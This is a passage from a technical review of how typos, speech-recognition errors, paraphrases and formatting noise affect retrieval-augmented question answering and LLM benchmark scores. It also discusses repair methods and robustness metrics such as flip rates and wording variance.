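| Natural Questions, 25% typos | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Natural Questions, redundant text | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| BioASQ, 25% typos | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| BioASQ, redundant text | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The pattern supports their diagnosis, but all the correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in the final results. The method can help identify which stage to examine first, but it can't measure how many wrong answers each stage caused.

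Swapping the inputs gives a more direct answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, ran each misspelled question through four arrangements. The language model received either the noisy or the clean wording, together with the documents found by either the noisy or the clean wording. If F(wording, documents) is the score, the total loss splits into two parts:

F(clean, clean) − F(noisy, noisy) = [F(clean, clean) − F(clean, noisy)] + [F(clean, noisy) − F(noisy, noisy)]

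Only the documents change in the first bracket, which measures the damage through the search, and only the wording changes in the second, which measures the damage to the reading. Suppose the four scores are 60 with everything clean, 48 with clean wording and noisy documents, 55 with noisy wording and clean documents, and 45 with everything noisy. The search then accounts for 12 of the 15 points lost and the reading for 3. Changing the wording first gives a slightly different split, 10 for the search and 5 for the reading, so a careful report would give both.

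In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, each swap raised the score on its own, and making both raised it the most. The misspellings were therefore damaging both stages, and both were worth repairing.

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of noisy questions and imperfect retrieval separately in nine models, using 6,000 questions about company reports, economic surveys and US housing programmes. For the "query" score, models receive the correct document and a question altered with character errors, changed words, changed grammar or irrelevant additions. For the "retrieval" score, they receive a clean question and whatever documents three vector retrievers find. To score on retrieval, a model must answer correctly if it can do so without the documents or if they contain the answer, and otherwise reply that the information isn't there.

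| Model | Query | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.583 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.337 |

GPT-4.1-mini handled altered questions better than the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, but did far worse with documents from a real search. A developer who saw only an overall score would not know that the problem was how the model used the documents.

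RARE's query score is the share of altered questions that a model answered correctly. Its failures include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so GPT-4.1's score of 0.645 doesn't mean that noise lowered its accuracy by 35 points. Zeng and colleagues found that altering the question did less harm than altering the documents, but neither score in the table comes from a test that sends a noisy question to the retriever. The scores therefore leave out retrieval errors, which caused most of the damage from typos on Natural Questions.

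### What QE-RAG's misspellings cost

QE-RAG covers the whole process from question to answer. Zhang and colleagues took six question sets, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and used a program to add three kinds of error. Spelling errors came from a list of common misspellings. Keyboard errors replaced a letter with a neighbouring one, and visual errors replaced it with one that looks similar, as handwriting recognition might. The three kinds occur in a ratio of 3:1:1. In each question chosen for corruption, the program selected words with a probability of 30%, then altered characters in the selected words with the same probability.

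QE-RAG includes one version of each question set with errors in 20% of the questions and another with errors in 40%. This makes it more like ordinary traffic than a set in which every question is noisy, but the clean questions also make the measured effect of noise smaller. With BGE as the retriever, a standard system averaged 41.84 F1 when all the questions were clean, 38.04 when 20% had errors and 34.39 when 40% did, across six question sets and two language models (Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B).

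If the clean questions in the mixture scored the same as before, the whole 3.80-point loss came from the fifth of the questions that were misspelled, an average of 19 points per misspelled question. The 40% version gives almost the same figure, 7.45/0.4 or 18.6 points. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the errors left the users' meaning intact and kept the original answers without checking them, so some of the misspelled questions may be unanswerable.

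Retrieving more documents isn't an easy solution. Perçin and colleagues still saw the effects of noise when the retriever returned more documents. In QE-RAG, scores rose and then fell as the number of documents went from 1 to 15, because irrelevant documents distract the language model.

### Restoring punctuation and spelling

The simplest repairs change the question before it reaches the rest of the system. Ravichander and colleagues tried several on NoiseQA's natural sets, with BERT as the model. The table gives F1 scores.

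| Repair | Noise | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a final question mark | Human speech | 67.13 | 73.65 |
| Spellchecker | Retyped questions | 81.84 | 83.25 |
| Replace names with similar ones from the passage | Retyped questions | 81.84 | 82.22 |
| Replace nouns and adjectives with similar ones from the passage | Retyped questions | 81.84 | 82.60 |
| Replace nouns and adjectives with similar ones from the passage | Human speech | 67.13 | 67.01 |

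The question mark helped because BERT had learned from SQuAD to expect one, so the gain reflects BERT's training more than it reflects speech, and a current language model may gain much less. The spellchecker recovered 1.41 points, half of what BERT had lost to typing errors.

The passage-based repair treats any question word that doesn't occur in the passage as a possible error. It finds the passage word that differs by the fewest characters and substitutes it if the two are similar enough. For example, it can change "llama" in a question to "Lama" if the passage contains "Lama". It made speech results slightly worse overall, probably because a recogniser often produces a word spelled quite differently from the right one. It also can't undo a reversal like the one in the mistranslated question about the Grainger Market, where it could correct only the spelling of the name.

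Ravichander and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that the method needs the passage in advance. That suits questions about a manual or a privacy policy, but in an open search the system has to repair the question before it has found the relevant passage.

Ordinary spellcheckers work without a passage, but they miss errors that are themselves words, such as "llama" or "retting". They also wrongly flag unfamiliar terms. Perçin and colleagues give the example of "agentic", which became common in discussions of AI before dictionaries included it. In a specialist system, the rare words that a spellchecker flags may be the most important ones for the search.

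### Letting a language model rewrite the question

Correcting questions with a language model did great damage in QE-RAG, although a language model seems a better corrector than a spellchecker because it knows more words and can use the context. Zhang and colleagues simply asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 to correct each question before the search, and the average score on clean questions fell from 41.84 to 27.93. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the score fell from 63.32 to 33.99.

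They attribute the damage to overcorrection, the tendency of language models to replace unusual wording with something more common and fluent. A model might, for example, "correct" a rare name into a better-known one. The loss is so large, though, that the models may also have been doing something else, such as answering the question instead of returning it. Both models are small and date from 2024, so a stronger one might follow the instruction better. Any developer can easily check for this problem by running clean questions through the corrector and counting how many come back changed.

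Zhang and colleagues then built a corrector that retrieves documents before correcting the question. The system searches with the misspelled question and gives the results to the language model along with the question. The model writes a corrected question, and the system searches again with it. If even one document from the first search contains the right spelling of a name, the model can copy it, much as NoiseQA's repair copied words from the passage.

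An untrained model tends to start answering the question when it sees the documents, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 20% of which had errors. Because the training set included clean questions, the model could also learn to leave them unchanged. The table compares this repair with others, using results averaged over both language models and all six question sets.

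| System | Clean | 20% of questions misspelled | Accuracy drop (F1 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 41.84 | 38.04 | 3.80 |
| Standard, with a prompt to consider possible errors | 41.76 | 37.94 | 3.82 |
| Direct correction by the language model | 27.93 | 26.89 | 1.04 |
| Retriever trained on misspelled questions | 42.33 | 39.09 | 3.24 |
| Trained retriever and trained corrector | 42.33 | 40.16 | 2.17 |

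Warning the model about possible errors did not help, perhaps because the warning comes after the search has already gone wrong. Direct correction has the smallest drop in score from clean to noisy questions, but only because its score on clean questions is so low. A repair therefore has to be judged by its score on noisy questions as well as by the size of the drop.

With both the trained retriever and the trained corrector, the system lost about 11 points instead of 19 for each misspelled question, by the same estimate as before. Adding the corrector hardly changed scores on clean questions in any of the six sets, so it seems to have avoided the overcorrection problem. Zhang and colleagues also combined the corrector with four more elaborate retrieval methods, and it helped in all but one of the 24 comparisons using Llama 3. The exception was a method that compresses the documents, on HotpotQA.

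Cleaning up hesitations also risks removing too little or too much. A developer could have a language model strip false starts from a transcript before the search, but the model would have to identify which words the speaker withdrew. In Disfl-QA's question about Normandy, the right version keeps "Normandy" and drops "Norse". If the model deleted both names or kept the wrong one, the result would still look like a valid question. The language model that writes the answer should therefore receive both the original transcript and the cleaned one, so that it might detect the mistake. QE-RAG didn't test its corrector on hesitations.

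### Training on noisy questions

The other approach is to leave the question unchanged and train the model to handle the noise. Ravichander and colleagues used their programs to add noise to about 90,000 SQuAD training questions and retrained BERT on the noisy and clean questions together. Its score on human speech rose from 67.13 to 75.89 F1, while its score on clean questions fell by 0.77 points. The gains on the other natural sets were small, 0.85 points for translation from German and 0.59 for typing.

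Adding a question mark raised scores on speech three quarters as much as retraining did. The two repairs probably overlap, since BERT learned to handle unpunctuated questions by training on transcripts. On otherwise clean questions with no final question mark, the version trained on synthetic speech noise scored 82.9, and the original scored 79.6.

That version also scored higher, 68.6 instead of 66.0, when the researchers deleted every noun and adjective from the questions. This result is not entirely reassuring, because a model can become robust to damaged questions by relying more on clues from the passage and less on the question. That would help when the recogniser drops a word, but it could hurt when two questions about the same passage differ by a single word.

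Training a retriever works differently, because the retriever has to rank passages instead of picking out an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with the following loss, which is small when the vector of a misspelled question q′ is close to the right passage d⁺ and far from wrong passages d⁻:

L = −log [ e^(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(q′, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage has a similarity of 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss 0.35. If training raises the similarity of the right passage to 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. Repeating this over many questions moves the vectors of misspelled questions closer to those of the passages that their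 clean versions would have found.

Sidiropoulos and colleagues similarly trained their vector retriever on synthetic speech noise. On questions with synthetic speech noise, the share with the answer in the first five passages rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with 400 noisy training questions, 48.7% with 4,000 and 54.8% with 40,000, so most of the gain came with large amounts of data. The retriever did as well on clean questions as before.

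The gain did not carry over fully to real speakers. The table gives the results for the 700 questions that people recorded.

| Training of the retriever | Synthetic voice | Human voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean questions only | 38.9% | 16.6% |
| With added typing errors | 46.9% | 24.8% |
| With added synthetic speech errors | 55.4% | 30.0% |

Training the retriever on synthetic speech errors nearly doubled its score on questions in human voices, but it still failed to find the answer for 70% of them. A test with the synthetic voice would have suggested that the problem was more than half solved. Scores also varied with the synthetic voice's accent. The retriever trained on an American accent scored 54.8% on the full test set with that accent, 53.5% with an Australian one and 46.4% with an Indian one.

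However, training on one kind of noise can also help with another. In the table, training on typing errors gave more than half of the improvement on human speech, although typing errors look quite different from a speech recogniser's mistakes. In NoiseQA, BERT did best on natural typing errors after training on synthetic speech noise rather than synthetic typing noise.

QE-RAG tested whether its repairs carry over to new questions, but not to new kinds of errors. Zhang and colleagues trained only on HotpotQA and found gains on the other five question sets. With Llama 3 and 20% misspelled questions, the trained retriever and corrector raised scores by 3.6 points on Natural Questions but only 0.3 on HotpotQA. The same program generated the misspellings in all six sets, so the results don't show how well the system would handle real users' mistakes.

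### Repairs that only fix the format of the answer

Some repairs look much more powerful than they are because they deal with a different fault. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 39 percentage points on noisy multiple-choice questions, but the noise it describes is mainly irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:" in the prompt. This noise cut the score of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, from 43% to 0% on a test of common sense.

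Random guessing would score above 0%, so the model must have stopped producing anything the scorer recognised as an option. Its score is therefore a poor measure of whether it understood the questions.

The repair restricts what the model can choose. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token. Yao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the probability of each token that isn't on a list of permitted answers, such as the letters of the options. They add up the adjusted values over all the steps and pick the highest total. This method, together with a prompt that names the permitted answers, brought Gemma back to just over 40%.

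The method is useful for a multiple-choice test or a menu, but it can't restore a misspelled name or find a missing document. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the answer has several tokens or needs free wording. Most questions that people ask a chatbot need such answers. The best penalty also varied between models, so a developer would have to retune it after every change of model.

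### Which repair to use

Fixing the interface helps both the retriever and the language model, since both then receive a better question, and the gain can be large. In NoiseQA, switching from Kaldi to Google's recogniser raised BERT's score on human speech by more than any repair of the question or the model did. But many developers buy speech recognition or translation as a finished service and can't change how it works. They can only choose between suppliers, and to choose well they need to test each service with the rest of their system.

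Rewriting the question works with any retriever and language model, and the developer can read the rewritten version to see what went wrong. The main danger is that the rewriter confidently changes a word that was right. This matters most when users ask about people, products or drugs with unusual names, and these errors may barely affect an average score because each name occurs so rarely. Searching with both the original and the corrected question would limit the damage but require a second search. None of these studies tested that combination.

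Training avoids the risk of a wrong correction and does little harm to performance on clean questions. It can also bring larger gains, but these depend on how well the training noise matches what users do, and a developer has to repeat the work when the retriever or the recogniser changes. Companies that use a language model through a supplier's service may be able to train only their retriever. That would suit Natural Questions, where losses from typos were tied more closely to the search than to the reading, but not the redundant biomedical questions, where the language model failed even when given the correct documents.

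## What do noisy questions reveal that an accuracy figure hides?

Suppose a model scores 85% on 100 clean questions and 84% on the same questions with noise. The noise may have made one correct answer wrong, or it may have made eight correct answers wrong and corrected seven others. The one-point drop also doesn't show whether another model lost more accuracy. To find out, researchers compare each model's answers to the clean and noisy versions of each question.

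The widest comparison so far is *Brittlebench* (2026, revised in October), by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, mostly from Meta. It alters six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways and tests eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

### How Brittlebench alters the questions

The 15 changes fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typing errors, deleted common words such as "of" and "to", joined words, split words, extra spaces around punctuation, and runs of spaces inserted at random.
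- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o, which changed the words, the grammar or whatever it liked.

Only the word-level changes look like keyboard noise, and they add a lot of it. Each word has a 50% chance of a typing error, several times the error rate in NoiseQA's retyped questions. Each character has a 10% chance of being followed by a run of up to ten spaces, so a 60-character question has about six such gaps, mostly inside words.

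Romanou and colleagues checked whether questions kept their meaning after the four changes they considered most likely to damage it: typing errors, deleted words, joined words and split words. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered questions, and it flagged only five as having lost something essential. In some of these, the change had broken up a phrase such as "greater than".

Three experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0% of it. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, the experts probably thought most of the remaining 6% were damaged. If 6% of the questions had become unanswerable and Claude Opus 4.5 guessed among four options on each, its average score would fall by about three points for that reason alone: (78.6 − 25) × 0.06 = 3.2. The reported 99.8% preservation rate may therefore be too high. The detailed check also leaves out the runs of spaces, which lowered Claude's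 score more than any other change.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the accuracy drop in points for four of the models, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean score (%) | 78.64 | 73.97 | 81.53 | 66.41 |
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 |
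| Common words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.99 |
| Runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 |
| Words joined | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of changes by its most damaging one, which gives a word-level drop of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. Claude's largest drop comes from runs of spaces, and GPT-5's comes from typing errors. The average drop over all six word-level changes is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The largest drops also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

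GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores probably understate how well it can handle noisy questions. Apart from padding, every change lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, including spaces around punctuation and paraphrases that barely affected Claude. Such a uniform loss might come from some difference between the clean run and the others rather than from the wording, but one run per condition is too few to tell.

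Padding did the most harm to some open models. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 16.5, but GPT-5's by only 0.8. This matters to developers whose software assembles prompts automatically, but few users type questions this way.

A score can also drop for reasons that have little to do with understanding the question. In HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs, the word-level changes cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their code, producing invalid variable names such as "numbe r", so the programs could not run. The same model lost only 3.2 points to word-level changes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

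Romanou and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects Claude Opus 4.5 against typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces. This noise lowered Claude's score by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). Reasoning therefore reduced the loss by only 0.41 points, or about 15%. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the reasoning slightly lower on the noisy questions, which may be why it helped so little.

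Claude's clean score is much higher here than the 78.64% in the main results. For this comparison, the researchers excluded questions when they could not extract an answer from the reply, and pooled the rest instead of weighting each benchmark equally. Some of the larger drops in the main results may therefore come from replies in the wrong format rather than wrong answers.

### Does noise change which model comes first?

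Noise can change how models rank, which may matter more to someone choosing between them than the size of the drop in accuracy. In NoiseQA, BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on clean questions but very differently on spoken ones. In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of the pairings of one benchmark with one kind of change.

That figure counts any change of order, even when two nearly equal models swap places. The rank correlation gives a better idea of how much the order changed. For n models, it is

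1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank on the clean questions and its rank on the altered ones. With six models, the denominator is 210. If two neighbours swap places, each has d = 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. If all six swap in pairs, it is 0.83.

For typing errors, the average correlation was 0.82, so the typical disturbance was about as large as three swaps between neighbours. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. When the prompt included solved examples, the correlation for typing errors rose to 0.95.

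These reorderings mostly disappear in the overall averages. None of the six word-level changes altered the order of the open models' average scores over the six benchmarks, at least when the models were given no solved examples, but other changes did. With quotation marks, Qwen3-4B scored 68.5% and overtook Qwen3-8B, which fell to 62.0%. With new words in the questions, Llama 3.1 70B overtook Llama 3.3 70B by one point. For typing errors, the 63% figure is mainly a reason not to choose a model by its rank on a single benchmark.

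Paraphrasing seems to disturb rankings even less when the models differ widely in ability. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They then gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models, nearly all of them open.

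Kendall's tau between the rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs kept their order, so with 34 models, about 28 of the 561 pairs changed places.

The ranking results of Lunardi and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues are compatible. With 34 models, a few swaps in rank hardly affect tau, but they would count as a changed ranking in Brittlebench. The models' average accuracy also ranged from 24% to 87%, and a paraphrase is unlikely to lift a model from the bottom of that range to the top.

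Changing the format of a question can have a larger effect. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), an earlier study of leaderboards, shuffled the answer options. Kendall's tau between the rankings of 11 models before and after the shuffle was 0.564, which means that 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed places. Real users of a chatbot rarely supply answer options, so this is a problem with multiple-choice testing more than with noisy questions.

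The order of the models held, but most scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. The size of the loss is less clear, because the original questions average about 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally but about 0.55 if each question does. The loss could therefore be as much as five percentage points or as little as one.

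Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions during training. A model that had memorised those questions would score higher on them than on any reworded version, even if it could read both equally well. Their evidence is weak. Older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen, tended to show more drops, but the trend across only six benchmarks was not statistically significant.

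### Flips that cancel out

A prediction flip occurs when a model answers one version of a question correctly and another version wrongly. The accuracy drop counts only the balance between the two directions:

accuracy drop = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / number of questions

flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / number of questions

In the example of the model that lost eight questions and gained seven, the drop is one point and the flip rate is 15%.

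Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for flips of this kind in eight models, including GPT-5.5. They left the questions unchanged but put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each one, to see whether irrelevant text would affect the answer. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and ran the models with no reasoning, or as little as each model allowed.

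Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single answer can't show whether the added text caused a flip. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question alone and 20 with added text, two for each of ten different texts. They compared the share of correct answers between the two sets.

The first measure, instability, is the average size of the change in accuracy per question, regardless of direction. If one question goes from 100% correct to 60% and another from 20% to 60%, the average score does not change, but the instability is 40 points. The second measure is the average loss among the 10% of questions whose accuracy fell most. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

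| Model | Clean score (%) | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
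| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average score did not change, yet it lost nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and gained as much elsewhere. Anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the added text made no difference.

The figures in the table exclude the instability expected from chance alone. Two sets of 20 answers to the same prompt will differ somewhat, and picking the worst tenth exaggerates the difference. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew both sets from the answers given without added text and measured the apparent instability. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, it was 2.2 points, nearly half of the 4.6 points they had observed, and they subtracted it. A flip count based on one answer per version has no such correction and may be much too high.

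The questions that changed were different for each model. The correlation between the changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00 across pairs of models. Sampling error can't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its answers. A developer therefore can't use one model to identify which questions will be fragile for another.

Results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than results on clear ones. Results were somewhat more likely to change on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the added text, but that inconsistency did not predict whether they would get better or worse.

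Reasoning did more to prevent flips here than it did to reduce the average drop in Brittlebench. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, instability fell less, from 3.1 to 1.7 points, perhaps because reasoning can correct a mistake in a calculation but may not help a model recall a fact. The two studies used different models and noise, so they don't show that reasoning always reduces flips more than it reduces the average drop.

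Ten thousand tokens of made-up words are unlike anything a user would type, but even ten tokens caused some instability. Adding a conversation about 20 other questions, which is more realistic, made GPT-5.4's answers less stable than adding made-up words did. These results show that a stable average accuracy is poor evidence of stable answers, though they don't show how many answers a typing error would flip.

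Paraphrases also change many individual answers. In the 34-model study, between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, got at least two different answers across the original wording and its five paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues always took the model's most probable option, so chance played little part. Their count includes changes from one wrong option to another, which are not prediction flips. They also did not have people check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

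### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Romanou and colleagues combine all versions of a question into a single measure. They ask how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much comes from different versions of the same question.

Let p be the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, and let m be the average of p over all questions, which is the model's overall score. The variance of right and wrong answers is m(1 − m), and it splits exactly into two parts:

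m(1 − m) = average of (p − m)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part, item difficulty, is large when the model gets some questions right in nearly every version and others wrong in nearly every version. The second part, wording, is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a question it gets right half the time. The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total.

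Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models in Brittlebench, and for more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its answers counts as an effect of wording. The shares also depend on which changes the researchers included. Leaving out the quotation marks, for example, would probably lower the share for several open models.

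A high share is easy to misread as a high number of unstable questions. The table shows three invented models.

| Invented model | Score | Total variance | Wording part | Wording share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 60% of questions always right, 20% always wrong, 20% right half the time | 70% | 0.210 | 0.050 | 24% |
| B: 95% always right, 5% right half the time | 97.5% | 0.024 | 0.0125 | 51% |
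| C: a fresh guess among four options for every version | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 100% |

Model A is unstable on a fifth of the questions and model B on a twentieth, but B's wording share is more than twice as high. B has no questions that it always gets wrong, so its few unstable questions account for half of its small total variance. The wording part, before it is divided by the total variance, ranks the two models correctly, since it is four times as large for A as for B. Anyone who reports the share should also report the wording part or the flip rate.

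The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but for less on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have largely mastered both sets, so they now differ only in their sensitivity to wording. This explanation fits model B and is plausible for MMLU, but it is less convincing for GPQA, on which Zhang and colleagues measured clean scores of only 51% to 70%, even for newer models. Guessing, as in model C, may explain more of the GPQA result.

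### Does robustness come with mastery?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, an IBM-led paper, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust simply by getting better at a task. If so, developers could spend less effort on testing them with noise.

Nine open models answered 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, to GPQA. Each item had 24 versions, combining two paraphrases of the prompt, two or four solved examples, two settings for the randomness of the answers, and three kinds of formatting: normal text, text with spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and text with a random string at each end. None of the versions contained typing errors.

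A model counted as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, robustness rose almost linearly with performance, which explained 92.4% of its variance. On IMDB, where the models scored between 95% and 97%, they were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this result with a chance baseline to show that high scores alone don't produce it. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently in each version, would be right in all 24 with a probability of 0.97²⁴, or 48%. The models were right in all 24 far more often than that.

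But the baseline treats every item as equally difficult. Suppose instead that a model is always right on 90% of the reviews and right 70% of the time on the rest. It again scores 97% and is robust on about 90% of the reviews, far above the baseline, although its answer changes on one review in ten. Beating the baseline shows that errors are concentrated in certain items, as they are on almost any test.

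The figure of 92.4% also reflects differences between datasets more than differences between models. The average score was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and most of the variation in robustness probably comes from this range of difficulty. Within a dataset, models with similar scores can differ greatly in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger was robust on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%. Someone choosing between the two could not tell from their scores which one gives steadier answers.

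In an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness across datasets. But within one of those datasets, on company finances, Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust of the 14 models and also had the lowest score. It was right only 4% of the time, so it had little room to change.

The dispute with Brittlebench comes partly from the choice of measure. If models A and B from the table above repeat the same wrong answer on each question they always get wrong, A is robust on 80% of the questions and B on 95%. B is then more robust than A by the IBM-led measure but more brittle by Brittlebench's wording share. So the findings that wording dominates on MMLU and that mastery brings consistency can both be true of the same answers.

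The two studies also used different noise. Typing errors and deleted words were among the most damaging changes for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but the IBM-led study tested neither kind of change. It also left out closed models because of their cost. The paper says its conclusions may not extend to stronger disturbances.

The sides disagree over whether robustness rises steadily with performance. In the study of paraphrases, models with more than 15 billion parameters fit that pattern, with a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and the share of questions that got a single answer. For smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that such models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question. The scores support a simpler version of this explanation, since several of the weakest models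 have the same score on all six benchmarks, as they would if each always chose the same option number.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer exception in the training of individual models. Further training to turn Google's base model gemma-4-12B into a chat model raised its MMLU score from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its instability from 6.7 to 8.4 points and its loss in the worst tenth from 24.5 to 40.7. Qwen3.5-9B became less stable too, although its score hardly changed. These results contradict the idea that robustness rises steadily as scores improve, but not the claim about mastery, because neither model had mastered MMLU.

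*MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that switching between 24 reasonable prompts generally moved models' scores by 4 to 5 points on MMLU but by only about 2 on the harder MMLU-Pro. This also appears to contradict the claim that robustness comes with mastery, since one might then expect scores on the harder test to vary more. But an average score can stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so these results don't show which test had the more consistent answers.

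The evidence supports a limited version of the IBM-led claim: on tasks that models have nearly mastered, most answers stay the same when the format or prompt wording changes. It doesn't support the advice to measure robustness less. Even on IMDB, the models changed their answer on 6% to 19% of the reviews, and the gpt-oss results show that a high score can hide a large difference in consistency. The IBM-led study included no typing errors, so it can't show whether the claim holds for them.

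## Do these tests predict what happens with real users?

These tests only partly predict what happens with real users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models full descriptions of ten medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same cases named one less than 35% of the time. Many had left out symptoms, and many didn't pass on the model's correct suggestions.

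A noisy-question challenge set changes questions without changing their meaning, so it can't reproduce what happens when a user asks vaguely or leaves out a fact. In those cases the right answer may change. Sometimes the best reply is another question, which the answer keys of SQuAD and MMLU don't allow for.

### How real questions differ from test questions

WildChat, the largest public record of how people use chatbots, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label 500 WildChat queries. The model labeled more than 75% as underspecified, meaning that nobody could give a concrete answer without guessing what the user wanted. It also labeled 75% as having more than one valid answer, including 89 queries with an unlimited number of valid answers.

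WildChat includes requests for creative writing, which normally have many valid answers, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of users ask their questions badly. Replies to creative requests can still inform or mislead. *WildClaims* (2025) describes a creative-writing conversation that contains claims about feudal Japan, which the user may take as fact without having asked a factual question.

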